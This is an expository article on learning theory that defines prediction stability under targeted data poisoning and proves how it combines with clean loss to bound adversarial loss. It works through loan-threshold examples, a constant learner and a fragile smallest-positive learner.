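# Prediction Stability in Learning Theory: Its Definition, Why It Is Not Enough Alone, and How It Combines with Low Error to Give Robustness to Altered Training Data

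## Learning from training data that an adversary can alter

A learning algorithm has prediction stability if its prediction on a random test point rarely changes when someone replaces a limited number of its training examples. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) defined the property in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, which adds an adversary to the ordinary setting of statistical learning theory. In data poisoning, the adversary corrupts part of the training data so that the trained system later makes mistakes. Resisting this attack takes a low error rate as well as stability, because a stable algorithm can still predict badly, and an accurate one can become inaccurate when its training data is altered.

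### Samples, learners and loss

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. Each past loan is one example: a description x of the borrower and a label y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A sample S is a list of n examples. The theory assumes that the examples come independently from a fixed probability distribution D, which the lender does not know. A learner is a rule L that turns any sample S into a function L(S), and L(S)(x) is the label that function predicts for x. For now the learner is deterministic, so the same sample always yields the same function.

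The clean loss of a learner, written ε, is the probability that it mislabels a random test point after training on an unaltered random sample:

ε = Pr over S ~ Dⁿ and (x, y) ~ D of [ L(S)(x) ≠ y ]

Both the sample and the test point are random here, and they are independent of each other.

### Hypothesis classes and VC dimension

No learner does well on every distribution when data is limited, so theorists compare a learner with the best function in some fixed set, called the hypothesis class. If the lender represents each borrower by a credit score between 0 and 1, a simple hypothesis class is the set of threshold functions. Each has a cutoff a and predicts 1 exactly when the score is at least a.

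The VC dimension d of a class measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1, because a cutoff can be placed above or below a single score to give it either label, but with two different scores no cutoff accepts the lower and rejects the higher. If the lender works in ten regions and sets a separate cutoff in each, the class has VC dimension 10. Ten borrowers from ten different regions can receive any of the 1,024 possible labellings, but among eleven borrowers two must share a region, and a single cutoff cannot give those two every combination of labels.

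A distribution is realizable if some function in the class makes no errors on it. For thresholds, this means that everyone above a certain score repays and everyone below it defaults. The agnostic setting drops that assumption. Borrowers with equal scores may behave differently, so even the best cutoff may make errors, and its loss is written OPT. Theorists judge an agnostic learner by its excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds OPT. If OPT is 0.10 and the learner errs 13% of the time, the excess loss is 0.03. With clean data, good learners reach a loss of order d/n in the realizable setting and an excess loss of order √(d/n) in the agnostic one. If d is finite, both go to zero as the sample grows.

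### The poisoning game

Now let an applicant who is going to default find a way to tamper with the lender's records. Hanneke and colleagues mention a loan applicant of this kind as a motivating case. The game, in the form given by Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, runs as follows:

1. The adversary picks a distribution D.
2. A sample S of n examples and one test example (x, y) come independently from D. The point x is the target.
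3. The adversary looks at S, x and y, and replaces up to ηn of the examples in S with any examples at all. The result is S′.
4. The learner trains on S′. It has no information about which examples are false or which point is the target.
5. The learner predicts a label for x, and the adversary wins if that label is not y.

The adversary's budget η is the largest fraction of the n training examples it can alter, and k = ηn is the same limit as a number of examples. If ηn is below 1, the adversary cannot alter any examples, so theorems about the game usually assume n ≥ 1/η.

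This adversary is stronger than most real ones. A real loan applicant, for example, is unlikely to see the lender's whole file. Security researchers assume such knowledge on purpose. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) describe erring towards overestimating the attacker as common practice. A guarantee against the strong adversary also holds against every weaker one, such as one that can only flip labels. If the learner uses random bits, it also matters whether the adversary sees them before choosing the replacements. Both versions occur in the literature.

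To write down the loss in this game, let dist(S, S′) be the number of positions at which two samples of equal length differ (their Hamming distance). The adversarial loss of a learner is

Pr over S ~ Dⁿ and (x, y) ~ D of [ there is an S′ with dist(S, S′) ≤ ηn and L(S′)(x) ≠ y ]

The words "there is" stand inside the probability. The adversary may therefore choose a different S′ for every sample and every target, and a single successful choice is enough. Since S′ = S is always allowed, the adversarial loss is never smaller than the clean loss. (Comparing L(S′)(x) with L(S)(x) instead of with y gives the change probability, λ, which is the measure of prediction stability.)

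In a separate problem, the training sample is clean and the adversary perturbs the test point. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that a guarantee over all distributions needs no more examples in this setting than in ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

### What the adversary gains from knowing the target

In the loan example, suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and borrowers repay exactly when they score 0.5 or more. The lender has 1,000 records and chooses the cutoff that makes the fewest errors on them. With clean records, the loss is about 0.1% or less. The adversary can replace ten of the records, or 1%.

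An applicant with a score of 0.49 wants the loan. About ten records lie between 0.49 and 0.5, all of them defaults. If the applicant relabels those as repaid, a cutoff just below 0.49 fits the file perfectly, and the lender approves the loan. Ten changes can move the cutoff even further. Replacing a true record near the cutoff with a false one adds an error to the correct cutoff and removes one from the wrong cutoff, so ten replacements can make up a gap of nearly twenty errors. The adversary can thus push the cutoff down to about 0.48 or up to about 0.52.

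An adversary with no particular target must choose a single altered file, which produces one wrong cutoff and errors on about 2% of applicants. If the adversary knows the target first, it can choose which way to move the cutoff for that applicant. It can then cause an error on any applicant between 0.48 and 0.52, so the adversarial loss is about 4%.

That is only a factor of two, but the gap becomes large with ten regions, each holding about 100 of the records and supplying a tenth of the applicants. Without a target, ten replacements cause errors on about 2% of all applicants, however the adversary spreads them. With a target, the adversary puts all ten into the target's region, where they make up 10% of the records instead of 1%, and the cutoff there can move by about 0.2 in either direction. This means 40% of applicants are exposed, but any single attack still causes errors on only 2%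 of them, so a lender that monitored average accuracy would barely notice it.

A function that errs on 2% of applicants ordinarily has a 2% chance of erring on a fresh applicant, because the function was chosen independently of that applicant. This reasoning fails in the poisoning game, where the altered sample depends on the target x, and so does the function trained on it. Each function the adversary can induce may err only on a small region, but the regions together can be large, and the adversary can cause an error on x if any of them contains it. Chornomaz and colleagues give this loss of independence as the reason the problem falls outside classical models of learning.

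The regions can even cover everything. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, constructed a case in three dimensions, where the hypothesis class consists of halfspaces: functions that label points by which side of a plane through the origin they fall on. Half of the probability lies evenly on a circle at height 1, where every label is +1, and half on a circle at height −1, where every label is −1. A horizontal plane separates the circles without error. Given a target, the adversary flips the labels on a short arc centred on it, and on the arc diametrically opposite on the other circle. Each arc has probability η/3, so in a large sample the flips almost certainly stay within budget. A tilted plane now fits all the altered labels. The altered sample looks exactly like an honest sample from a different realizable distribution, and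 a learner that would learn that other distribution well must get the target wrong. (Against learners that may output functions outside the class, the adversary also shifts the arc by a random amount, so that the target is not always at its centre.)

Therefore, any learner whose clean loss goes to zero on all realizable distributions has an adversarial loss near 1 on this one, for any constant η, however small. Gao and colleagues note that the argument requires a clean loss much smaller than η. A learner can therefore withstand a constant fraction of altered data only if its guaranteed clean loss is at least order η.

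### Where the model comes from

Theorists studied corrupted samples long before they studied attacks with a specific target. Valiant proposed malicious noise in 1985, and Kearns and Li analysed it in 1993. In that model, each example independently has probability η of coming under the adversary's control, and the adversary may then replace it with anything. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise in 2002. The nasty adversary sees the entire clean sample and then chooses which examples to corrupt, about ηn of the n examples. It can therefore pick out and remove the most informative examples, which a malicious adversary cannot do.

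Neither adversary knows the test point, and the damage is correspondingly mild. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, collect the known limits: under mild conditions on the class, the best error for a deterministic prediction rule is η/(1 − η) with malicious noise and 2η with nasty noise. Given enough examples and unlimited computing time, a brute-force search for the function that agrees with the most examples gets to order η in both models, for every class of finite VC dimension. No factor of d appears, just as the 2% in the loan example did not grow with the number of regions. (For algorithms that must run fast the two models can come apart. Blanc and colleagues show that when the distribution of the points x is fixed in advance, the tolerable rate of malicious noise can exceed that of nasty noise by any constant factor, under a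 standard cryptographic assumption.)

The goal of withstanding altered training data came from computer security. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) sorted attacks on learning systems along several axes. One separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory ones, which only probe the trained system. Another runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one point or a few, to indiscriminate ones. They observed that targeted attacks are more sensitive to small movements of the decision boundary, and suggested randomising the boundary as a speculative defence. Their 2010 paper gives an example of a targeted causative attack. A spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words learns from the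 harmless message to let the pitch through.

*Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (2017) gave a formal version in which the adversary sees the test example before tampering but may insert only examples that the true distribution could have produced. Gao and colleagues then defined learnability against an adversary that replaces examples freely, which they described as essentially the targeted version of nasty noise. Their main positive result is that if the adversary can replace b of n examples, and b/n goes to zero as n grows, then every class that is learnable from clean realizable data remains learnable under targeted poisoning.

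One of their proofs takes only a few lines. The learner picks √(n/b) examples at random and trains on those alone. The chance that the pick contains any altered example is at most √(n/b) · b/n = √(b/n), which goes to zero as b/n does. The number of examples picked keeps growing, so the learner's error on clean data also goes to zero. With a million examples, a hundred of them altered, the learner trains on a hundred examples, and with probability at least 99% all of them are genuine. This method discards almost all the data, and it fails if the adversary can predict the random pick. A second method trains on many separate parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. It works even when the adversary knows the learner's random bits.

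Both arguments rely on b/n going to zero, so they don't cover an adversary who can alter a fixed fraction η of the data, such as 1%. Hanneke and colleagues showed that, in the realizable setting, the smallest adversarial loss a learner can guarantee against such an adversary is of order dη, capped at a constant. The same factor d appears in the ten-region example, where a budget of 1% of all the data amounts to 10% of the data around the target.

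## The definition of prediction stability and the bound it gives

An adversary can win the poisoning game in two ways. The learner's prediction on the target may be wrong before the adversary alters the data, or the adversary may be able to turn a right prediction into a wrong one. Hanneke and colleagues separated accuracy from sensitivity to altered data by using the change probability λ, which is how often the adversary can change the prediction, whatever the true label is. Together with the clean loss ε, λ determines the adversarial loss to within a factor of two.

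### What the definition measures

For a learner L, a distribution D, a sample size n and a budget η, the change probability is

λ = Pr over S ~ Dⁿ and x ~ D_X of [ there is an S′ with dist(S, S′) ≤ ηn and L(S′)(x) ≠ L(S)(x) ]

where D_X is the distribution of the points x without their labels. Hanneke and colleagues call L (n, σ, η)-prediction stable with respect to D if λ ≤ σ. Suppose the lender's learner is (1000, 0.04, 0.01)-prediction stable. Then for at least 96% of random pairs of a 1,000-record file and a new applicant, no replacement of ten records would reverse the decision.

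The random sample S and point x fix the reference prediction L(S)(x). As in the adversarial loss, the replacement S′ is a worst case, however unlikely it would be to arise by chance. This can make λ much larger than the effect of ordinary accidents. If a clerk swapped ten random records in the lender's file for ten new honest ones, hardly any decision would change. Yet about 4% of applicants could each get their own decision reversed with ten well-chosen replacements. (Older notions of stability mostly consider the replacement of a single example, chosen without regard to x.)

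The formula compares two predictions by the same learner and does not use the true label of x. A learner that always predicts 0 therefore has λ = 0. The labels in S still matter, because the learner trains on them.

A smaller λ means a more stable learner. The term "prediction stability" can be confusing because Chornomaz and colleagues use it for λ itself, so a learner with a prediction stability of 0.01 is more stable than one with a prediction stability of 0.2.

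The change probability λ is defined for a learner, meaning a whole training procedure. A single trained function has no λ because its training is over and the adversary can no longer affect it. Gao and colleagues likewise define their loss under attack for learners, because a learner normally returns a different function when the data changes. Their adversary may also reorder the altered sample, whereas the distance in the formula above compares samples position by position. This makes no difference for the lender's learner, which ignores the order of the records. It could matter for a learner that splits the file into consecutive blocks, because a shuffle can change every block without altering any record.

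### Estimating the change probability without labels

The lender can estimate λ from applicants whose loans have not yet ended. For each of, say, 500 such applicants, it checks whether altering ten records could reverse the decision. If it could for 20 of them, the estimate is 4%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. This estimate is for a single file, but λ also averages over files, so a full estimate requires repeating the check on several files.

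No such method exists for ε, which the lender can estimate only from applicants whose outcomes it knows. Two populations of applicants can have the same scores, uniform between 0 and 1, and differ only in that applicants scoring between 0.5 and 0.6 repay in one and default in the other. A lender with a cutoff of 0.5 makes identical decisions in both populations, and the same decisions are changeable, but its error rates differ by ten percentage points. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this for test data that may differ from the training data. Without assumptions about the classifier, labelled training data and unlabelled test data identify its accuracy on the test data only if they also identify how labels depend on points.

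λ is hard to compute because showing that even one prediction is not changeable requires ruling out every S′ within budget, and there may be infinitely many. For the single cutoff, counting records is enough. If more than twenty records lie between an applicant's score and the cutoff, ten replacements cannot move the cutoff past that applicant. Most learners have no such shortcut, and Hanneke and colleagues note that the exact answer can be impossible to compute.

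We can still bound the fraction of changeable predictions from both sides. It is at least the fraction that some attack changed. For the upper bound, we can use certificates, each of which is a number of replacements that a prediction provably survives. The fraction of changeable predictions is at most the fraction without a large enough certificate. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) computes upper and lower bounds of this kind for one test point at a time, against an attacker who can only alter labels.

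Certificates remain useful to a lender whose file may already contain false records. If an adversary turned the original file S into S′ with k replacements, then k replacements also turn S′ back into S. So if a prediction made from S′ stays the same under any k replacements, the lender would have made the same prediction from S.

### Proof of the bound

Hanneke and colleagues state the connection between the three quantities as an observation:

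max(ε, λ) ≤ adversarial loss ≤ ε + λ

(The middle term in their printed formula lacks the "Adv" mark that distinguishes adversarial from clean loss elsewhere in the paper.) They leave the proof to the reader. It is short and also gives an exact formula for deterministic learners.

Fix a sample S and a test example (x, y). Call this case wrong if L(S)(x) ≠ y, and changeable if some S′ within budget gives L(S′)(x) ≠ L(S)(x). The adversary wins exactly when the case is wrong or changeable:

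- If the case is wrong, the adversary leaves the sample alone and wins.
- If it is changeable, then L(S)(x) and L(S′)(x) are different labels, so they cannot both equal y. The adversary hands over whichever of S and S′ leads to the wrong one.
- If it is neither, every sample within budget leads to the prediction L(S)(x), which is y, and the adversary loses.

The probability that a case is wrong is ε, and the probability that it is changeable is λ. Adding them counts the cases that are both wrong and changeable twice, so

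adversarial loss = ε + λ − Pr(wrong and changeable)

The two-sided bound follows because the probability that at least one of two events happens is at least the larger of their probabilities and at most their sum.

λ does not depend on the true label y, but it still gives a lower bound on an error rate because the adversary knows y. If the adversary can cause two different predictions, at least one of them is wrong, and the adversary can choose that one.

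The argument holds for any number of labels. Suppose a learner reads handwritten digits, the true digit is 5, the clean prediction is 3, and the adversary can change that prediction to 8. Both predictions are wrong, so the adversary succeeds with either. With only two labels, any change to a wrong prediction corrects it, so the adversary does best to leave a wrong prediction alone. The lower bound can fail if there are more than two labels and the adversary wants a particular one. If it needs the learner to read a 7, being able to change a 3 to an 8 doesn't help, though the case still counts towards λ.

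The proof also works for weaker adversaries, such as one that can only flip labels, as long as λ and the adversarial loss are defined over the same set of permitted changes and that set includes leaving the sample unchanged.

For numerical predictions, let the loss be the distance between the prediction and the truth, and let λ be the average of the largest change the adversary can cause. The upper bound still holds by the triangle inequality, but the lower bound on the adversarial loss halves to λ/2, because the truth can lie between the original and altered predictions. For example, if the adversary can move a prediction from 10 to 14 and the truth is 12, the prediction changes by 4, but its error is only 2 both before and after the change.

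### One hundred cases

The following table sorts 100 equally likely pairs of a sample and a test example by whether the clean prediction is right and whether the adversary can change it.

| Clean prediction | Changeable within budget? | Cases | Counts towards ε | Counts towards λ | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | 90 | No | No | No |
| Right | Yes | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | No | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
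| Wrong | Yes | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 100 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The clean loss is 5%, the change probability is 7%, and their overlap is 2%, so the adversarial loss is 5 + 7 − 2 = 10%. The general bound, which does not use the overlap, gives a range of 7% to 12%.

The same ε and λ can give either end of that range. If the seven changeable predictions were all right, they would add to the five wrong ones, and the adversarial loss would be 12%. If they included all five wrong ones, it would be 7%. In general, the adversarial loss equals ε + λ when every changeable prediction is right, and it equals the larger of ε and λ when every wrong prediction is changeable or every changeable prediction is wrong.

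The upper end of the range is at most twice the lower end, because the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. The two ends nearly coincide when ε or λ is close to zero. In both examples, almost all of the adversarial loss comes from instability. The lender with a single cutoff has a clean loss of at most about 0.1% and an adversarial loss of about 4%, so its λ is between 3.9% and 4%. With ten regions and about 100 records in each, the clean loss is about 1% or less and the adversarial loss is about 40%, so λ is between 39% and 40%.

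Similar formulas appeared earlier in work on adversaries that perturb the test point. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) write the error under such attacks as the natural error plus a boundary error. The boundary error counts the points that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for the adversary to push them across. In the table above, the corresponding sum is the 5 wrong cases plus the 5 that are right but changeable.

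Perturbing a test point x might also change its true label, in which case a changed prediction would be correct. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compared definitions that require a changed prediction with definitions that require an error, and found that they can give significantly different results. The definitions agree if the original predictions are right and small perturbations don't change the true label. In targeted poisoning, the second condition always holds because the adversary never changes x. The first may not hold, so the exact formula counts the original wrong predictions separately.

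### Excess loss

The upper bound carries over to the agnostic setting. Subtracting OPT from both sides gives

adversarial loss − OPT ≤ λ + (ε − OPT)

so the excess loss under attack is at most the change probability plus the ordinary excess loss. Suppose OPT is 0.10, the learner's clean loss is 0.13 and its change probability is 0.05. Its excess loss under attack is then at most 0.08, and its adversarial loss at most 0.18.

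Subtracting OPT from the lower bound shows only that the excess loss under attack is at least λ − OPT, which is no constraint if λ is below OPT. A better bound holds when there are two labels and the class contains the best possible predictor, which assigns every point its likelier label. On a changeable case, the adversary can always make the learner err, while the best predictor errs with probability at most 1/2, so each changeable case adds at least 1/2 to the excess. On the other cases, the learner cannot beat the best predictor on average. The excess loss under attack is therefore at least λ/2, however noisy the labels are.

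### Two goals for a designer

A designer can use the bound to split robustness into two tasks, finding a learner with low loss on clean data and making its predictions hard to change. Chornomaz and colleagues, for example, prove separate bounds on λ and on the ordinary excess loss of a randomised learner and then add them. The second task is necessary because the lower half of the bound implies that every learner with a small adversarial loss also has a small change probability.

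It also turns limits on robustness into limits on ε and λ together. In the realizable setting, the limit is of order dη, so every learner has some distribution on which its clean loss ε or its change probability λ is at least half that large. If a learner achieves this order, both ε and λ are at most of that order.

Computing λ doesn't require true labels at the test points, so a designer can compare the stability of two training procedures on a large unlabelled pool and save the labelled examples for measuring accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to perturbed test points. It bounds the error under attack by a stability term, which can be estimated from unlabelled points alone, plus a standard bound on ordinary error, which requires labels.

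Their main example has two clouds of points in m dimensions, centred at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin, with one label for each cloud. Given on the order of m unlabelled points, a learner can find the direction that separates the clouds. A single labelled point then shows which cloud has which label. With high probability, the resulting classifier errs on at most 1% of points even under attack. Zhai and colleagues quote a theorem of Schmidt and colleagues that any learner using only labelled points, and fewer than about √m/log m of them, errs nearly half the time under attack.

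Unlabelled data reduces the need for labels less under poisoning. Zhai and colleagues could adjust a single function until its predictions were steady on unlabelled points. Lowering λ requires changing how the learner responds to its training sample, which must be labelled.

Progress on one goal can also undo progress on the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example with points spread evenly over an interval, where the label alternates between stripes as wide as the distance the adversary can move a point. A classifier that gets every point right has no natural error, but the adversary can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label gets half the points wrong with or without an attack, so it has the lower error under attack.

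Zhang and colleagues turned their formula into a training method, TRADES, which minimises a weighted sum of the error on the true labels and the change in the output when the adversary perturbs the point. TRADES reached about 57% accuracy under attack, in a setting where a group of earlier defences had reached at most about 47%.

### Limits of the guarantee

λ and the bound each apply to one distribution, one sample size and one budget. In the ten-region example, a budget of 1% exposes about 40% of applicants. At 2%, the adversary can move a region's cutoff by about 0.4 in either direction, which exposes 80%. At 2.5%, it can reverse the decision on nearly anyone. A low λ at one budget therefore does not show that λ is low at twice that budget.

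The distribution can affect λ just as much. Suppose that half of all borrowers score exactly 0.2 and default, and the other half score exactly 0.8 and repay. About 500 records support each decision, so replacing ten of them changes neither decision. The lender with a single cutoff therefore has a λ of practically zero on this population, compared with about 4% on the one with uniform scores, even with the same sample size and budget. For this reason, general robustness theorems bound λ over every distribution in some class, such as all realizable distributions.

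Because λ is an average over samples and points, it also does not show which predictions are at risk. A value of 1% could mean that every applicant is exposed on one file in a hundred, or that the same 1% of applicants are exposed on every file. The second case is much worse for those applicants, and for a lender whose adversaries are among them. The game draws the target at random, so an adversary who can choose the target may have a success rate far above the adversarial loss.

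Experiments on attacks have the same weakness. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out that evaluations usually report an average success rate over randomly selected targets, which hides how well an attack works on the most vulnerable ones. They rank test points from easy to hard to poison using only information from a model trained on clean data, such as how its predictions develop during training. A defender can then give extra protection to the points that are easiest to poison.

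A certificate can show that an individual prediction is safe from change, but that prediction can still be wrong. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, developed a stronger guarantee that the prediction is also correct. Their method assumes that the true labels follow some function in the hypothesis class. If the adversary altered at most a fraction η of the sample, the true function disagrees with at most a fraction η of the altered sample. The learner therefore considers every function in the class with at most that many errors. The true function is one of them, so wherever they all agree, their shared label is correct. Where they disagree, Balcan and colleagues prove that essentially no learner could give such a guarantee, because given the data, any of these functions could be the true one.

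With a clean file of 1,000 records and a budget of ten, the cutoffs with at most ten errors lie between about 0.49 and 0.51, and the lender can guarantee its decision on everyone outside that range. An adversary can shift the range to include any chosen applicant between 0.48 and 0.52. These are the same 4% of applicants whose decisions the adversary could reverse before, but now it can only make the lender withhold its guarantee. The guarantee assumes that repayment follows a single cutoff, which a certificate that a prediction will not change does not require.

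## The learner that always predicts zero, and an accurate learner that one example can break

The simplest perfectly stable learner always predicts 0, and Hanneke and colleagues mention it as an example of a useless learner. On an easy task, we can calculate its error and stability and compare them with those of an accurate learner that a single false example ruins.

In this task, the points are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 for points at or above 0.5 and 0 for points below it. The sample has n = 7,000 examples, and the adversary may replace one of them, so k = 1 and η = 1/7,000.

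### The constant learner and other rules that ignore their data

The constant learner outputs the function that is 0 everywhere, whatever its sample. Its λ is therefore 0, even if the adversary replaces all 7,000 examples. It errs on every point from 0.5 upward, so half of its predictions are wrong and ε = 0.5. The identity from the previous section gives an adversarial loss of 0.5 + 0 − 0 = 0.5, the same as the loss without an attack.

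The same reasoning applies to any learner that ignores its sample and always outputs the same function. Its λ is 0, and its adversarial loss equals its clean loss. A lender that sets its cutoff at 0.45 by company policy, without looking at its records, errs on 5% of these points with or without an attack. If the policy set the cutoff at 0.5, the lender would never err, even under attack, but only because the company had picked the right cutoff before seeing any data.

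Conversely, if λ is 0 even when the adversary may replace the entire sample, then at almost every point the learner makes the same prediction for every sample, so it ignores its data.

The same problem arises in other fields that measure stability. In *Technical Note* (1994), Turney considered a learner trained on two independent batches of data from the same source, and measured how often the two resulting functions agree. The work was motivated by factory engineers, who lost confidence in decision trees that changed radically from batch to batch, even when the trees were accurate. Turney observed that a "learner" with constant output trivially maximises this measure. Pushing a learner towards any few favoured functions makes it more stable, but makes it more accurate only if those functions are good.

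In robust statistics, the breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of outliers that can move it arbitrarily far. A single outlier can do this to an average. A constant estimate never breaks down, so it gets the best possible score. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, argued that comparing breakdown points seems useful only among equivariant estimates, such as estimates of location that shift by c whenever all the data shift by c. A constant estimate does not shift with the data, so this condition excludes it.

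Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, offered several other definitions of breakdown. Under one, an estimate has broken down once the set of values that outliers can produce no longer depends on the true data. A constant estimate meets that condition even without outliers.

### The smallest-positive learner

Now take a learner that finds the smallest example with label 1 and predicts 1 from there upward. (If the sample has no positive example, it predicts 0 everywhere.) Let M be the position of that smallest positive example. On clean data, M lies at or just above 0.5, and the learner errs exactly on the points between 0.5 and M. The chance that no example falls within a distance t above 0.5 is (1 − t)⁷⁰⁰⁰, so the average distance from 0.5 to M is

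∫ (1 − t)⁷⁰⁰⁰ dt ≈ 1/7,001

and ε is about 0.00014, or one error in 7,000 predictions.

The adversary can change a prediction in two ways:

- If the target x is below M, the prediction is 0. The adversary replaces any example with the false example (x, 1), and the prediction becomes 1.
- If x is at or above M, the prediction is 1. The adversary replaces the example at M with a harmless negative one. The cutoff moves up to the next positive example, M₂, and every point between M and M₂ now gets the label 0. This gap also averages 1/7,001.

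Replacing one example cannot change the prediction at M₂ or beyond, because at least one of the examples at M and M₂ stays in the sample. One replacement can therefore change the prediction at exactly the points below M₂, so λ = 0.5 + 2/7,001 ≈ 0.5003.

The adversarial loss is also λ. Below 0.5, the planted example causes an error. Between 0.5 and M, the learner is already wrong, and between M and M₂, removing the example at M makes it wrong. Every wrong prediction is also changeable, so the overlap equals ε, and the identity gives ε + λ − ε = λ.

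Allowing the adversary more replacements raises λ only slightly. With k replacements, the adversary can remove the k smallest positive examples, and λ becomes 0.5 + (k + 1)/7,001. With ten replacements, λ is about 0.5016.

Neither stability nor low error implies the other. The constant learner's adversarial loss comes entirely from ε, while the smallest-positive learner's comes almost entirely from λ.

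Turney's measure would not reveal this weakness, because it compares functions learned from clean samples, which never contain a positive example at 0.2. On two independent clean samples, the smallest-positive learner's cutoffs differ by about 0.00014 on average, so the two functions agree on 99.99% of points.

This weakness comes from the learner's rule rather than the task. On the same task, the lender's learner, which picks a cutoff with the fewest errors on its sample, keeps λ below 0.1%. By the same reasoning as for ten replacements, one replacement can change the difference in errors between two cutoffs by at most two, so it cannot move the cutoff beyond the third-nearest example on either side of 0.5. The points whose predictions can change therefore extend, on average, at most 3/7,001 to each side of 0.5, so λ is at most 0.0009.

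### Attacks that use only correct labels

The attack on the smallest-positive learner needs a false label. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, studied an adversary that may add any number of correctly labelled examples. The smallest-positive learner is safe against this adversary because an added positive example must lie at 0.5 or above, so it can only move the cutoff closer to 0.5 and correct errors. The loss under attack stays at 0.00014. If the adversary must replace examples instead of adding them, it can also remove the example at M, and the loss doubles to about 0.0003.

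An adversary can break some other accurate learners by adding only correctly labelled examples. In one example from Blum and colleagues, each function in the hypothesis class predicts 1 inside an open interval and 0 outside it, and the learner outputs the longest such interval that fits the data. Suppose all true labels are 0. With 7,000 uniform examples, the longest gap between neighbours is about 0.0013, so the loss before the attack is also about 0.0013. But the adversary can add true negatives inside the other gaps until the gap around a chosen test point is the longest, and the learner then predicts 1 there. This attack works on every point outside the sample, although it usually takes hundreds or thousands of added examples.

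Adding one correctly labeled example to the training data can make a support vector machine (SVM) misclassify a test point, called the target. An SVM separates two labels with the plane farthest from the nearest examples on each side. In the construction of Blum and colleagues, the negative examples all sit at one pole of a high-dimensional sphere, and the positive examples are spread evenly over the opposite hemisphere, where the target also lies. In high dimensions, two random points on that hemisphere are almost always nearly at right angles, so no positive example is close to the target. The adversary adds one correctly labeled negative example just outside the edge of the hemisphere, on the target's side. This example is closer to the target than any positive one, and the SVM labels the target negative.

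The number of examples needed to prevent this grows exponentially with the dimension. In 3,000 dimensions, even with 300 million training examples, the theorem of Blum and colleagues implies that adding one example can cause an error on more than 6% of points on average. A bound by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, quoted by Hanneke and colleagues, shows that the SVM's clean loss is then at most about 0.001%. So learners that don't trust every positive label can also be accurate without being robust.

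### When positives are rare

The constant learner can look good if most labels are 0. If the true cutoff is moved to 0.99, only 1% of points are positive, so the learner has ε = 0.01 and λ = 0. The bound correctly gives it an adversarial loss of 1%, but if the positives are fraudulent loan applications, the learner misses all of them.

The constant learner misclassifies every positive, but its overall loss is only 1% because that loss weights each class by how common it is (0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 0% = 1%). Computing the loss separately for positives and negatives reveals this failure. The identity still holds within each class, because its proof considers one case at a time. Among the positives, the constant learner has a clean loss of 1 and a change probability of 0. The table gives the adversarial losses on this task, again with 7,000 examples and one replacement.

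| Learner | All points | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Smallest-positive | 99.03% | 2.9% | 100% |
| Fewest errors | at most 0.09% | at most 4.3% | at most 0.04% |

The sample contains about 70 positives, and the fewest-errors cutoff can move past at most three of them, which gives the 4.3%. The always-zero learner misses all the positives and the fewest-errors learner misses at most about one in 23, but their error rates over all points, 1% and 0.09%, might both seem acceptable.

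Every learner does badly, though, on sufficiently rare positives. Hanneke and colleagues prove their lower limit of order dη using points that each have probability η/2, which here is 1 in 14,000. Such a point appears at most once in about 91% of samples, so the adversary's one replacement can relabel or remove any copy. If the true label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, any learner can then only guess. A high loss on positives this rare is therefore not evidence of a bad learner.

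### One distribution and a whole class

The bound applies to one distribution at a time, so if all labels are 0, it correctly gives the constant learner an adversarial loss of 0. Learning a hypothesis class requires more. In the definition that Gao and colleagues use, for any desired loss and failure probability, one sample size must work for every realizable distribution. To show that a learner fails, we can therefore pick the distribution after seeing the learner and the sample size. Hanneke and colleagues likewise require a useful learner to at least learn the class in the ordinary, non-adversarial sense.

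The tasks in the next table are all realizable by thresholds. Each has uniform points, 7,000 examples and one replacement, and they differ only in the true labels.

| True labels | Constant: clean loss | Constant: adversarial loss | Smallest-positive: clean loss | Smallest-positive: adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 from 0.5 upward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.5003 |
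| 1 from 0.99 upward | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9903 |
| All 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each learner withstands the attack almost perfectly on one task and fails completely on another, but the constant learner fails even without an adversary. So does every other rule that ignores its data. If functions in the class can label some point either way, then a distribution that puts all its probability on that point, with the label the rule does not predict, gives the rule a loss of 1.

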